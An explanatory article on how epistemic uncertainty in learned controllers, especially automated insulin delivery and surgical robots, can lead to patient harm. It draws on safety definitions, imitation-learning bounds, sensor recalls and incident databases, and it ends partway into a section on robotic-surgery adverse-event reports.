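# Epistemic Uncertainty and Unexpected Harm in Real-Time Machine-Learning Control with Humans in the Loop

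## What kind of system, uncertainty and harm are meant?

Real-time machine-learning control uses a model learned from data to steer a physical process as it runs. In the cases that matter most for safety, a person is close to the process or inside it. A surgical robot moves instruments in a patient's body, an insulin pump doses its wearer around the clock, and a car steers itself while someone in the front seat watches the road. A wrong action by such a system can injure someone within hours, minutes or a fraction of a second.

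Engineers have built machines of this sort for decades, many of them without any learned component. Learning adds a difficulty because the model's behaviour comes from examples, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which those examples stop being a good guide. This is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data or a better model could in principle remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that remains even when the process is fully known, as with the roll of a fair die.

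### One turn of the control loop

A controller is the part of a system that turns measurements into actions. The plant is the thing it controls, such as a patient's glucose metabolism or a car on a road. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose. Software then estimates the state of the body, meaning the glucose level, how fast it is changing, and how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. A dosing algorithm chooses the next dose, and the pump delivers it. The dose lowers glucose over the following hours, and the sensor measures the change, which affects the next decision. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action alters the measurement on which the next action depends.

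A learned model can do the estimating, the deciding, or both. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe a surgical robot that estimates the length or thickness of soft tissue from camera images and force signals, plans a movement, and drives its instruments along the planned path. The robot can learn the mapping from what it senses to what it does, called a "surgical skill", by scoring its own attempts or by copying the recorded actions of expert surgeons (imitation learning). In self-driving cars, Varshney and Alemzadeh place learned models mostly in the estimating step, where the software identifies and tracks other cars and pedestrians before the control system sends commands to the steering, brakes and throttle.

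In surgery, machine learning still rarely replaces the whole control loop. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), researchers are exploring end-to-end systems, but most learned components handle one part of the work, such as identifying organs, tracking instruments, recognising the phase of an operation, or performing a single skill like suturing. The phrase "AI surgical robot" therefore usually refers to a conventional machine with a learned component, and the effect of an error depends on where that component sits. A surgeon may notice and ignore a mislabelled organ on a screen, but a planner that acts on the same label will direct the robot to the wrong place even if its planning is otherwise sound.

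### The person in the loop and the person in the plant

A human in the loop is a person who gives commands to the system, supervises it or can override it, such as a surgeon at a robot's console. The robot converts the surgeon's hand, wrist and finger movements into precise movements of miniature instruments, which cut and stitch the patient's tissue. The patient, who gives no commands, is a human in the plant, meaning a person whose body or behaviour is part of what the machine controls.

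The wearer of an insulin pump has both roles. Their metabolism is the plant, but they also hear the alarms, can stop the delivery and, with many pumps, enter their meals. When asleep at night, they may be unable to do any of this, even though the pump is still acting on their metabolism.

The roles bring different unknowns. A person in the loop may send a mistaken command or miss a warning, while a person in the plant changes in ways the model must account for, such as when tissue shifts under the needle or a pump wearer falls ill or goes for a run. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite earlier findings that the surgeon's expertise, the type of surgery and the patient's medical history all affect the chance of complications. A data set that records only the instruments' movements omits much of this information.

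### Safety as a reduction of two things

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. The word is often used more loosely, to mean little more than that nothing has gone wrong yet. Varshney wanted a definition precise enough to relate to the mathematics of learning, and took this one from Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, philosophers who had compared safety practice across branches of engineering. Varshney and Alemzadeh then developed it.

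Harm here means an unwanted outcome whose effect on people exceeds a severity threshold. Slightly high glucose for an hour is unwanted but not severe enough to count as harm, while losing consciousness from low glucose is. The threshold depends partly on what society accepts. Varshney and Alemzadeh compare road traffic, where the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, with commercial aviation, where they put the accepted number in the tens.

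Risk is the expected harm from outcomes whose probabilities are known. If a needle driver slips once in ten thousand stitches and the size of the harm from a slip is known, the risk per stitch is the probability multiplied by the harm. This calculation isn't possible under epistemic uncertainty, because the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Varshney's definition covers both cases: reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". The second part separates this definition from ordinary risk management, since a team could halve the rate of every failure on its list without addressing one that nobody had listed.

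The definition also separates applications by how uncertain they are and how much harm their errors cause. Varshney observed that harmful errors and large uncertainty tend to occur together, although they don't have to. A web portal choosing its top news story can learn from billions of clicks, and a bad choice hurts nobody. Medical diagnosis offers far fewer cases to learn from, and each one matters. Real-time control of a body or a vehicle resembles diagnosis in both respects. It also has so many possible outcomes that, as Varshney and Alemzadeh say, nobody could list them all, let alone quantify the harm of each. They suggest working backwards from records of past incidents to learn which regimes are harmful.

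### What an average leaves out

The standard way to train a predictive model is to make its average error small. Suppose *x* stands for the inputs, such as the last few hours of glucose readings and doses, and *y* for the quantity to predict, such as glucose half an hour from now. A model *h* predicts *h*(*x*), and a loss function *L* scores the prediction against the truth, often by the squared difference. The risk of the model, in the statistician's sense, is its expected loss:

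$$R(h) = \iint f(x,y)\, L\bigl(h(x),y\bigr)\, dx\, dy$$

Here *f* is the probability density of each combination of input and outcome in the world. Nobody has access to *f*. What a developer has is a training set of *m* examples, and so the developer minimises the average over those instead, which is the empirical risk:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

This procedure, empirical risk minimisation, has good mathematical support. If the examples are independent draws from *f*, and the family of candidate models is not too complex for the amount of data, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as *m* grows. The procedure also contributes to safety, since a model with fewer errors will usually cause fewer of the expected harms.

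One weakness is in *L* itself, which measures the size of an error but not the harm it causes. Squared error, for example, is 1,600 whether a glucose prediction is 40 mg/dL too high or 40 mg/dL too low. But the overestimate may lead the pump to give insulin to someone who needs sugar, and it is far more dangerous when the true level is 80 than when it is 250. A loss that reflected harm to people would have to depend on the situation as well as on the size of the error. Developers can write such a loss, at least roughly, but the three gaps that Varshney and Alemzadeh find in the averaging would remain.

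**The training data may come from the wrong distribution.** The mathematics assumes that the training examples come from the same *f* as the cases met in use. Statistical techniques can correct for a mismatch only if the developer knows something about where the two differ. Training data for surgical robots often consist of elementary suturing gestures by well-trained surgeons, but real operations involve much more. In an example reported by the National Academies, a racing drone trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat the drone easily.

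**Even a representative sample contains few examples of rare events.** For those events, the model's output depends on its inductive bias, the built-in assumptions by which it extends a pattern beyond the examples. If a condition arises in one control cycle out of 100,000, a training set of 10,000 cycles will most likely contain no instance of it. Yet a pump that runs a cycle every five minutes will meet the condition about once a year. The average loss would not reveal the problem, because an error with a thousand times the typical loss, occurring that rarely, raises the average by only about one percent.

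**A low average risk may not protect anyone when a system is used only a few times.** Even a model with the lowest possible risk can do badly on the particular cases it handles. If a procedure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious injury, a hospital that performs it a hundred times has roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one injury, which would make its own injury rate at least ten times the nominal figure. Varshney concludes that for a diagnostic model meant for a handful of patients, the worst error matters more than the mean error.

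This last gap fits awkwardly under epistemic uncertainty, where Varshney and Alemzadeh put it. Chance variation among a hundred patients would persist even if everyone knew *f* exactly, so it is aleatoric by the usual definition. It is still a real gap in the averaging argument. A pump makes about a hundred thousand decisions a year, but all for one person, and good doses on other days do not make up for a dangerous one.

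### Four strategies from older engineering

Möller and Hansson sorted the ways engineers pursue safety into four groups, and Varshney and Alemzadeh look for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen removes the risk that the gas will ignite. In machine learning, this means using models that people can interpret and excluding input variables that have no causal effect on the outcome, so that quirks of the training data are less likely to influence the result. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count after-the-fact explanations of uninterpretable models as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the decision.

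*Safety reserves* are the spare strength in a structure, as when a builder uses a beam that can bear several times its intended load. For a learned model, let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use. If *R*\*(θ) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve knowing θ, a developer can choose the model *h* that keeps the worst-case shortfall small:

$$\min_h \max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

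The reserve extends only as far as the values of θ that the developer thought to include.

A system with *safe fail* remains safe when it stops working as intended, like an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch that halts a train. Some classifiers have a reject option, which lets them decline to answer and pass the case to a person. This option has two problems in real-time control. Classifiers usually reject cases close to the boundary between two classes, but distance from the boundary means very little in a region without data. A person also needs time to take over. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that only something like the dead man's switch would work on a scale of milliseconds.

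*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the device, such as audits, operator training and posted warnings. They also include publishing data as well as code, since a learned system's behaviour depends on both.

### Can probability express all uncertainty?

The definition of safety distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists reject this distinction because they hold that probability can capture both, but he keeps it.

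*It's all in your head* (2026) makes the case for the view he sets aside. Following the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, it treats probability as a rational degree of belief, whether the doubt comes from chance or from ignorance. De Finetti's representation theorem gives this some mathematical backing by allowing statements about chance to be read as statements about belief. If someone thinks the order of trials in a long series carries no information, their beliefs must behave as if every trial had the same unknown chance of success, with a spread of probability over what that chance might be.

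Ordinary probability can distinguish between two devices that are equally likely to fail on the next run, provided that one keeps the whole pattern of belief and not just that single figure. Suppose a long record shows that one device fails at random in 1% of runs. Another has no record, but its engineers are 99% sure that the design is sound and see a 1% chance that a flaw will make it fail every time. Each has a 1% probability of failing on the next run. A single test run would show whether the second device has the flaw, but would add almost nothing to what is known about the first. In a fleet of the first kind, failures will occur now and then, while in a fleet of the second kind either every device will fail or none will.

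Others doubt that people's beliefs are so exact. Several mathematical systems allow for less exact beliefs, for instance by letting a probability be an interval instead of a single number. In *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks*, Aambø (2026) compares four of these systems and proves that two, interval probability and a form of possibility theory, are structurally equivalent. The choice of notation may therefore matter less than the variety of systems suggests.

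Events that nobody has thought of are a harder problem for the probabilist. The engineers in the example could assign 1% to a flaw because they had imagined one. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the frame of an analysis, meaning its variables, categories and class of models, is adequate. Safety engineers speak of an unknown unknown, an operating condition that nobody considered during design and testing. Engineers can reserve some probability for "anything else", but they can't use that number to decide which sensor to add or which test to run. Varshney's separation therefore seems worth keeping in practice, even if de Finetti was right about what probability means.

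### Is the split between epistemic and aleatoric coherent?

The other dispute is newer and sharper. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, wrote the survey through which many in the field know the distinction, and they tied its importance to safety requirements. The most common way to put numbers on it uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is:

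$$H(Y\mid x) = I(Y;\Theta\mid x) + H(Y\mid \Theta, x)$$

Θ stands for the model's parameters, which the training data only partly determine. The first term on the right measures how much the predicted outcome varies across the versions of the model that are still plausible, and researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. The second term is the spread of outcomes predicted by a single version, averaged over those versions, and they interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty.

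Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning challenged this view. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, collect seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. Their simplest example is a yes-or-no prediction for which the data leave two candidate models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means how many models remain plausible, since only two do. A third school defines it by how much training data lies near the input, which the example does not specify.

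They find a similar conflict over aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error however much data one adds. One school calls this error irreducible and hence aleatoric, while another points out that a curve would remove it. An engineer who treats the error as noise may stop looking for a better model. In *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty miss this kind of model bias.

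Kirchhof and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots, which can ask the user a question and so turn irreducible uncertainty into reducible uncertainty. They grant that the old categories have been useful in more structured tasks with fixed inputs and outputs, and most controllers perform tasks of that kind. However, the conflict over the two candidate models does not involve chatbots.

Bickford Smith, Kossen, Trollope and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the confusion to researchers using two terms for many quantities. "Aleatoric" alone has been used for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the spread that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data, and the current estimate of that spread. They propose starting from a decision and the losses it could lead to. Uncertainty is then the loss one expects,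 given one's own beliefs, from taking the best available action. Its reducible part is the amount by which new data, collected under a stated plan, would lower that expected loss. When the loss is squared error, this uncertainty is the variance.

Young (2026) proved this complaint in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the paper's example, all the training data come from the first of two input regions, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, and the first region carries no information about that bit, so the model has one full bit of uncertainty about labels in the second region. The entropy formula classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of further data from the first region reduces it, while a single observation from the second removes it. The usual measure therefore contradicts the usual definition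 of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. An insulin controller trained only on people at rest could have the second kind if some trait of its wearer mattered only during exercise.

Yusuf Sale and colleagues defend the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty in a 2026 paper, summarised in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026). They argue that the split was always relative to a stated modelling setup, and that the critics have found faults in particular formulas. Earlier papers had also described the split as relative. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance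 until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it lands. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty, but keeps the distinction as a guide to intuition.

Alamri and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without saying which resource would reduce it, whether data, computing power or a richer class of models. They tested this on an artificial problem with a curved boundary between two classes, where they knew the true probabilities. A straight-line model stayed too uncertain however much data it received. Very small neural networks did too, but widening them fixed the problem. In another run, more data made an overconfident network more uncertain while bringing it closer to the truth, so a rise in reported uncertainty can be a sign of improvement.

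The critics are right about the formulas, and after Young's proof it is hard to treat the entropy term as a direct measure of what more data would fix. The defenders' relative version of the distinction still holds, and it suits control engineering well enough because "missing knowledge that more data *or a better model* could remove" covers both data and models. Under that definition, the straight line's leftover error and Young's hidden bit are both epistemic. But this definition leaves out time. A designer with a year can collect data on exercise or change the model. The pump has five minutes until its next dose and can usually remove neither kind of uncertainty before then.

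## How does missing knowledge turn into an injury?

A gap in a controller's knowledge can injure someone only when it affects what the controller does. In automated insulin delivery, the sensor's reading may differ from the true glucose level, the wearer's body may respond to a dose more strongly or weakly than the software's model predicts, or the wearer may be in a situation that the training data never contained. A wrong dose can do more damage because insulin takes hours to act and cannot be removed once delivered.

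People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, which many of the body's cells need to take up glucose from the blood. *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Kushner, Bequette and colleagues) gives the target range for glucose as 70 to 180 mg/dL. Glucose below 70 (hypoglycaemia) can cause seizures, coma and death. Glucose above 180 (hyperglycaemia) damages the eyes, kidneys, heart and nerves over the long term. A severe lack of insulin is also dangerous in the short term, because the body burns fat instead of glucose and acidic by-products build up in the blood (ketoacidosis). *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which describes a research dosing system, notes that too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days.

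### A wrong measurement

On 24 November 2025 Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which are worn on the arm to measure glucose, could give readings that were too low. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February 2026 the agency put the recall in its most serious class.

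The cause was a manufacturing fault unrelated to machine learning. Abbott (2025) traced it to one of several production lines. That line had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States. At the time of the announcement, the worldwide count was 736 severe events, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none of them in the US. Abbott called these events "potentially associated" with the fault, so some may have had other causes. The FDA dated the count of 736 to 14 November, so 124 more injury reports arrived in under eight weeks. Some of those may describe older events that people reported only after hearing of the recall.

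A false low glucose reading prompts a person to treat low glucose they don't have. The FDA describes people eating too much carbohydrate, or skipping or delaying their insulin. Both responses would help if the person's glucose really were low, but they raise it further if it is normal or high, and over a long enough period the lack of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis.

A dosing algorithm would make much the same mistake by reducing or stopping the insulin. The affected sensors could supply readings to automated systems, since Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* for British users refers those with a connected pump or insulin pen to that device's manual for the serial number. But the FDA described harm from people's treatment decisions and did not report how many of the injured had an automated pump. The recall is therefore evidence of what a false reading can do in a control loop, but it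 provides little evidence of how well any algorithm handles one.

Automation adds a difficulty because a feedback controller steers the sensor reading to the target, whatever the true level is. Suppose a sensor reads 150 mg/dL too low and the target is 110. The controller will withhold insulin until the reading settles at 110, when the true level is 260, and the pump's log will record glucose as on target. The algorithm can't use symptoms to detect the error, but a person may feel thirsty or ill and check with a fingerstick test, as both Abbott and the FDA advise when readings don't match symptoms.

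Errors in the other direction act faster. The American College of Physicians newsletter, ACP (2024), covered an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors that could read too *high*. The user or the pump may then give insulin the body doesn't need, which risks severe hypoglycaemia. That recall involved two reported injuries. The difference between two and 860 doesn't show which error is more dangerous, since the number of faulty sensors and the time people wore them may have differed greatly. Pumps can fail too. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) covered the Tandem Mobi recall over false blockage alarms that interrupted insulin delivery.

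### A wrong model of the person

Even with a perfect sensor, the controller has to predict what a dose will do. The following example shows how that prediction can fail. It is not dosing advice, and it leaves out food, earlier doses and the glucose the liver releases.

The wearer's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the target is 110. In the controller's model, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The controller therefore gives

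$$u = \frac{250 - 110}{50} = 2.8 \text{ units}$$

But the wearer has been exercising, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and one unit now lowers glucose by 75. The result is

$$250 - 2.8 \times 75 = 40 \text{ mg/dL}$$

This is far into the hypoglycaemic range. The sensor was accurate and the arithmetic was right, but the controller had one wrong number, and the reading of 250 could not have shown that it was wrong.

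The same wrong number is not always dangerous. If *G* is the starting glucose, *G*\* the target, *ŝ* the assumed effect of one unit and *s* the true effect, the final level misses the target by

$$G_{final} - G^* = \left(1 - \frac{s}{\hat{s}}\right)(G - G^*)$$

The miss is proportional to the size of the correction. If the glucose started at 150 instead of 250, the controller would give 0.8 units and the level would fall to 90, which is harmless. The direction of the model's error also matters. If the wearer were half as sensitive as the model assumed, and one unit lowered glucose by only 25, the level would fall from 250 to 180, and the controller could give more insulin later.

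A person's insulin sensitivity changes often enough to make such errors likely. Kushner and colleagues write that it differs between people and varies within one person with weight, activity and growth. Exercise, fever and stress alter it in the short term. *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that a person's need for background insulin can change from minute to minute. This uncertainty is partly epistemic, because a wearer can reduce it by telling the pump about a run. When Kushner and colleagues wrote, no direct sensor could reliably warn a pump of a coming meal or exercise session.

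A model learned from data can replace the fixed factor of 50, but it may get the direction of an effect wrong, not just its size. In *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023), a deep model trained on patients' records learned that carbohydrates *lower* glucose, with a negative average effect 95 minutes after eating. A likely reason is that people take insulin with their meals, so glucose in the records often falls after eating, and the model attributed the fall to the food.

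*PMB-NN* (2026) tested whether learned forecasters get the direction of a dose's effect right. Adding a large correction dose of insulin to the input should lower the predicted glucose. The prediction fell in a median of 1% and 11% of cases for two widely used kinds of neural network that process data in sequence, 41% for a transformer, 71% for a convolutional network, and 85% for the paper's own model, which combines a neural network with equations for the body's physiology. The physiological equations alone were right every time because their form fixes the direction in advance. All the models responded correctly to an added rescue dose of carbohydrate in nearly every case. But when the experiments raised the amount of carbohydrate still active from earlier meals, the paper's own model got the direction right in a median of only 56% of cases, about the same as for insulin still active from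 earlier doses (57%).

*From Prediction to Practice* (2026) found a related failure in a simulator, where researchers could change the background insulin rate and measure the true effect on glucose. Half an hour after a change, the effect was so small that a forecaster ignoring the insulin rate misjudged it by only 0.06 mg/dL. Five forecasters that used the rate misjudged the effect by between 15 and 53 mg/dL on average and ranked the effects of different rates largely in reverse.

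These are serious faults in a model that has to choose doses, and ordinary accuracy tests can miss them. A forecaster can predict glucose well as long as patients go on dosing as they did in the training data, because it needs only the usual pattern. A controller needs a model that can predict what would happen if the dose were larger or smaller. If the model wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, the controller could give insulin to try to raise low glucose. None of this happened to a patient, as the researchers tested forecasters, not pumps. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery system then used deep neural networks.

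### A situation absent from training

The wearer in the worked example had exercised, which is common enough that a designer might plan for it, but combinations of ordinary events are harder to plan for. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, describe someone who eats, reports the meal to the pump, takes the dose it recommends and then immediately exercises hard. Although each step follows the instructions, the exercise sharply raises insulin sensitivity while the meal dose is active, so the recommended dose can cause dangerous hypoglycaemia.

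Designers would have to test a very large number of sequences to find every case like this, because most people have no fixed schedule for eating and exercise. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that the usual practice is to make an unsafe result improbable, which works less well for a device that someone wears for years. They also suspect that untested situations explain a milder problem. Automated systems limited high glucose after meals in controlled studies, but in studies of daily use, including their own analysis, users still spent considerable time above the range, and more of it after larger meals.

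More data from the same wearer may correct a model that is wrong about sensitivity, but more data of the same kind won't help if a situation is missing from the data altogether, as Young's proof about the two regions showed. The designers would first have to realise that they needed recordings of people exercising after meals, and then obtain them.

### How a controller creates its own unfamiliar situations

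In a closed loop, the controller's own mistakes can produce unfamiliar situations, just as a wearer's habits can. The effect is clearest in imitation learning. Suppose a developer trains a controller to copy the insulin doses of expert clinicians. The experts dose well, so the recordings contain mostly glucose levels between 80 and 180. One night the controller gives slightly too much insulin and glucose drops to 60. The recordings contain few examples of what to do at 60, so the next dose is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong dose can move glucose even further from the levels in the recordings.

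Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the resulting damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in a run and *ε* the average probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations that the *expert* encounters. Let *J* be the total expected cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the learner π̂ and the expert π\* satisfy

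$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from the worst case, in which all the error falls on the first step. An average error of *ε* over *T* steps allows a probability of up to *Tε* of a mistake at that step. If the learner never recovers, all *T* steps go wrong, so the expected number of bad steps is up to *Tε* × *T* = *T*²*ε*.

A pump that runs a cycle every five minutes runs 288 cycles a day. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected damage would be 0.29 bad cycles a day if each error affected only its own cycle. The bound grows with the square of the number of cycles, so for one day it allows up to 83 bad cycles. Many controllers will do much better than this upper limit, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that in some problems the damage does grow that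 fast. After about three and a half days at this error rate, the bound exceeds the total number of cycles and so guarantees nothing.

Their remedy is to collect corrective data. In their method, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the partly trained controller runs and gets into trouble, and the expert records what should have been done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these examples to the training set, retrains the controller and repeats the process. If *ε* now stands for the error rate in the situations that the *learner* encounters, the bound becomes

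$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. (DAgger itself adds a small constant.) If an expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the damage grows in proportion to the length of the run. Ross and colleagues showed the benefit in a kart racing video game and Super Mario Bros.

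Insulin errors are harder to recover from. An overdose may stay active for six hours, or 72 cycles, even if an expert clinician takes over at once. With *u* at 72, the bound for the day is about 21 bad cycles, which is better than 83 but far above 0.29. If the overdose is fatal, no expert can recover, so *u* is as large as the number of cycles left in the run, and the bound again grows with the square of the run's length. DAgger also requires letting a partly trained controller make mistakes, which for insulin means using a simulator, so the corrective data are only as good as the simulated patient.

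A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), showed that the damage from plain copying can grow in proportion to *T* rather than its square if the developer trains with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. This holds if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one rule throughout the run, and the family of candidate models contains the expert's rule. Clinicians may well fail the first condition, since two of them can choose different doses for the same patient. The paper also proved that when the expert's choices vary, growth with the square of *T* can be unavoidable without some further condition resembling the ability to recover.

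The problem is worse for controllers whose actions are amounts, such as an insulin dose, rather than choices from a short list. A learner can choose the same item from a list as the expert, but it will rarely match a dose to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the ratio of such a learner's error in use to its error on the expert's data can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the plant is stable, meaning that it settles by itself after a disturbance, and the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable.

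In the proof, the learner faces two possible plants, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the recordings which plant is real. Each expert's way of acting keeps its own plant steady but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would copy either expert poorly. Any smooth, predictable rule that copies well will therefore destabilise one of the plants, and small errors there will grow at every step. A learner that knew how the plant responds could avoid the problem.

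The result has exceptions. Copying works if the expert's recordings are varied enough, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common robotics practices can prevent exponential error growth without repeated help from the expert. One is to commit to several actions at a time without checking new measurements in between, which works if the plant is stable by itself. The other is to add random disturbances while the expert is demonstrating, so that the recordings include small departures and their corrections. Both look hard to apply to insulin. A pump that commits to an hour of doses cannot respond to a sudden fall in glucose within that hour, and few clinicians would agree to randomise a patient's insulin beyond very small amounts. The experiments in these papers used simulated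 systems, games and text, so how fast errors would compound in a real glucose controller is still unknown.

### Delay between action and effect

The overdose in the worked example came from a wrong sensitivity, but delay can cause an overdose even when the sensitivity is right. Kushner and colleagues compare insulin to a car's accelerator pedal that takes time to respond and then sticks. Insulin from a pump has to pass from under the skin into the blood. Its effect peaks after about 75 minutes, and it remains in the body for three to five hours. Venugopalan and colleagues say full absorption can take up to six hours. A controller on a five-minute cycle therefore makes about 15 more decisions before its first dose reaches full strength.

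In another illustration, which is again not dosing advice, the same wearer is at 250 mg/dL and one unit really does lower glucose by 50. The controller gives 2.8 units, the right dose for a target of 110. An hour later, only 0.6 units have taken effect, and the reading is 220. A controller that uses only the reading gives another 2.2 units to remove the remaining 110 mg/dL. The wearer now has 4.4 units still to act, enough to lower glucose by 220 mg/dL, to zero. The wearer would lose consciousness or receive help long before that. Clinicians call this overlap of doses insulin stacking. For hospital patients, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends leaving more than three hours between correction doses of rapid-acting insulin.

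Pumps guard against stacking by tracking insulin on board, the amount from earlier doses that is still active. In the example, 2.2 units are still active and the wearer needs 2.2 units, so the correct second dose is zero. But the pump cannot measure active insulin, so it calculates the amount from the time since each dose and a setting for how long insulin lasts. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a simple version in which the estimate falls in a straight line, so with a four-hour setting, half of a 10-unit dose remains after two hours.

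The setting can therefore also cause harm when nobody knows how long the insulin will last. According to *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, insulin can last from two to eight hours, depending on the person and on factors such as exercise, stress, illness and heat. With a setting of four hours, the straight-line method would estimate that 2.1 of the 2.8 units remain after the first hour, which is close to the truth. With a setting of two hours, it would estimate 1.4, so the pump would give an unneeded 0.8 units and glucose would end at 70, on the edge of hypoglycaemia, instead of 110.

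Delay also slows learning from mistakes. If glucose is falling too fast three hours after a meal, the cause could be the meal dose, a later correction, a walk or an overestimate of the carbohydrates. The effects of several doses overlap by then, and the readings alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

### An action that nobody can undo

Most controllers can reverse a mistake. For example, a car that has drifted left can steer right. An insulin-only pump can't, because, as Venugopalan and colleagues note, insulin can't be removed from the body once the pump has delivered it. Kushner and colleagues compare this to a car with an accelerator but no brakes. After delivering too much, the pump can only stop giving more and wait for the liver to release glucose.

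In the worked example, the injury is therefore largely determined well before the sensor shows anything wrong. Suppose the pump detects the rapid fall when glucose passes 120. It can cancel all future doses, but the insulin already under the skin will keep acting, and glucose will still fall towards 40. Only something that raises glucose can then help. The wearer can eat sugar if they are awake and notice in time.

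Some experimental systems can partly counteract insulin by delivering glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* reports a trial of a device that delivers both hormones. No participant had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, and the side effects, which included nausea and headaches, were mild. Glucagon does not remove the insulin, so the device still has to deliver the right amount early enough.

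A controller cannot take back an insulin dose it gave wrongly, but it can give a dose it wrongly withheld five minutes later with little harm. This favours withholding insulin when the controller is uncertain, but only for a while, because going hours without insulin risks ketoacidosis.

Trials suggest that existing systems mostly avoid these dangers. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomised trials, found that automated delivery reduced the time children spent with low glucose in several trials and increased it in none. Severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both groups; one six-month trial had four events with automated delivery and three without. Investigators attributed cases of ketoacidosis to failures of the tube and needle that carry the insulin, or to people not using the device as instructed, and not to the algorithm. Trials of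 this size can show that a system improves glucose control in ordinary conditions, but they include too few severe events to show how it behaves in the rare situations where its model is badly wrong.

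## What do injury reports from robotic and AI-guided surgery show?

Researchers also look for rare failures in reports of incidents from everyday use. The main US collection is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public FDA database of incidents in which someone suspects that a medical device played a part. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain incidents, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

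### Fourteen years of reports on teleoperated robots

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their makers. Removing duplicates left 10,624 reports. They then used a program with grammar rules and dictionaries of surgical terms to extract the type of operation, the fault and the team's response from the written descriptions, and checked its output by hand.

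These robots had no learned control. A surgeon commanded each movement from a console, usually on Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. The study therefore describes an earlier kind of machine, and it shows what happens with the surgeon, robot and patient when something breaks.

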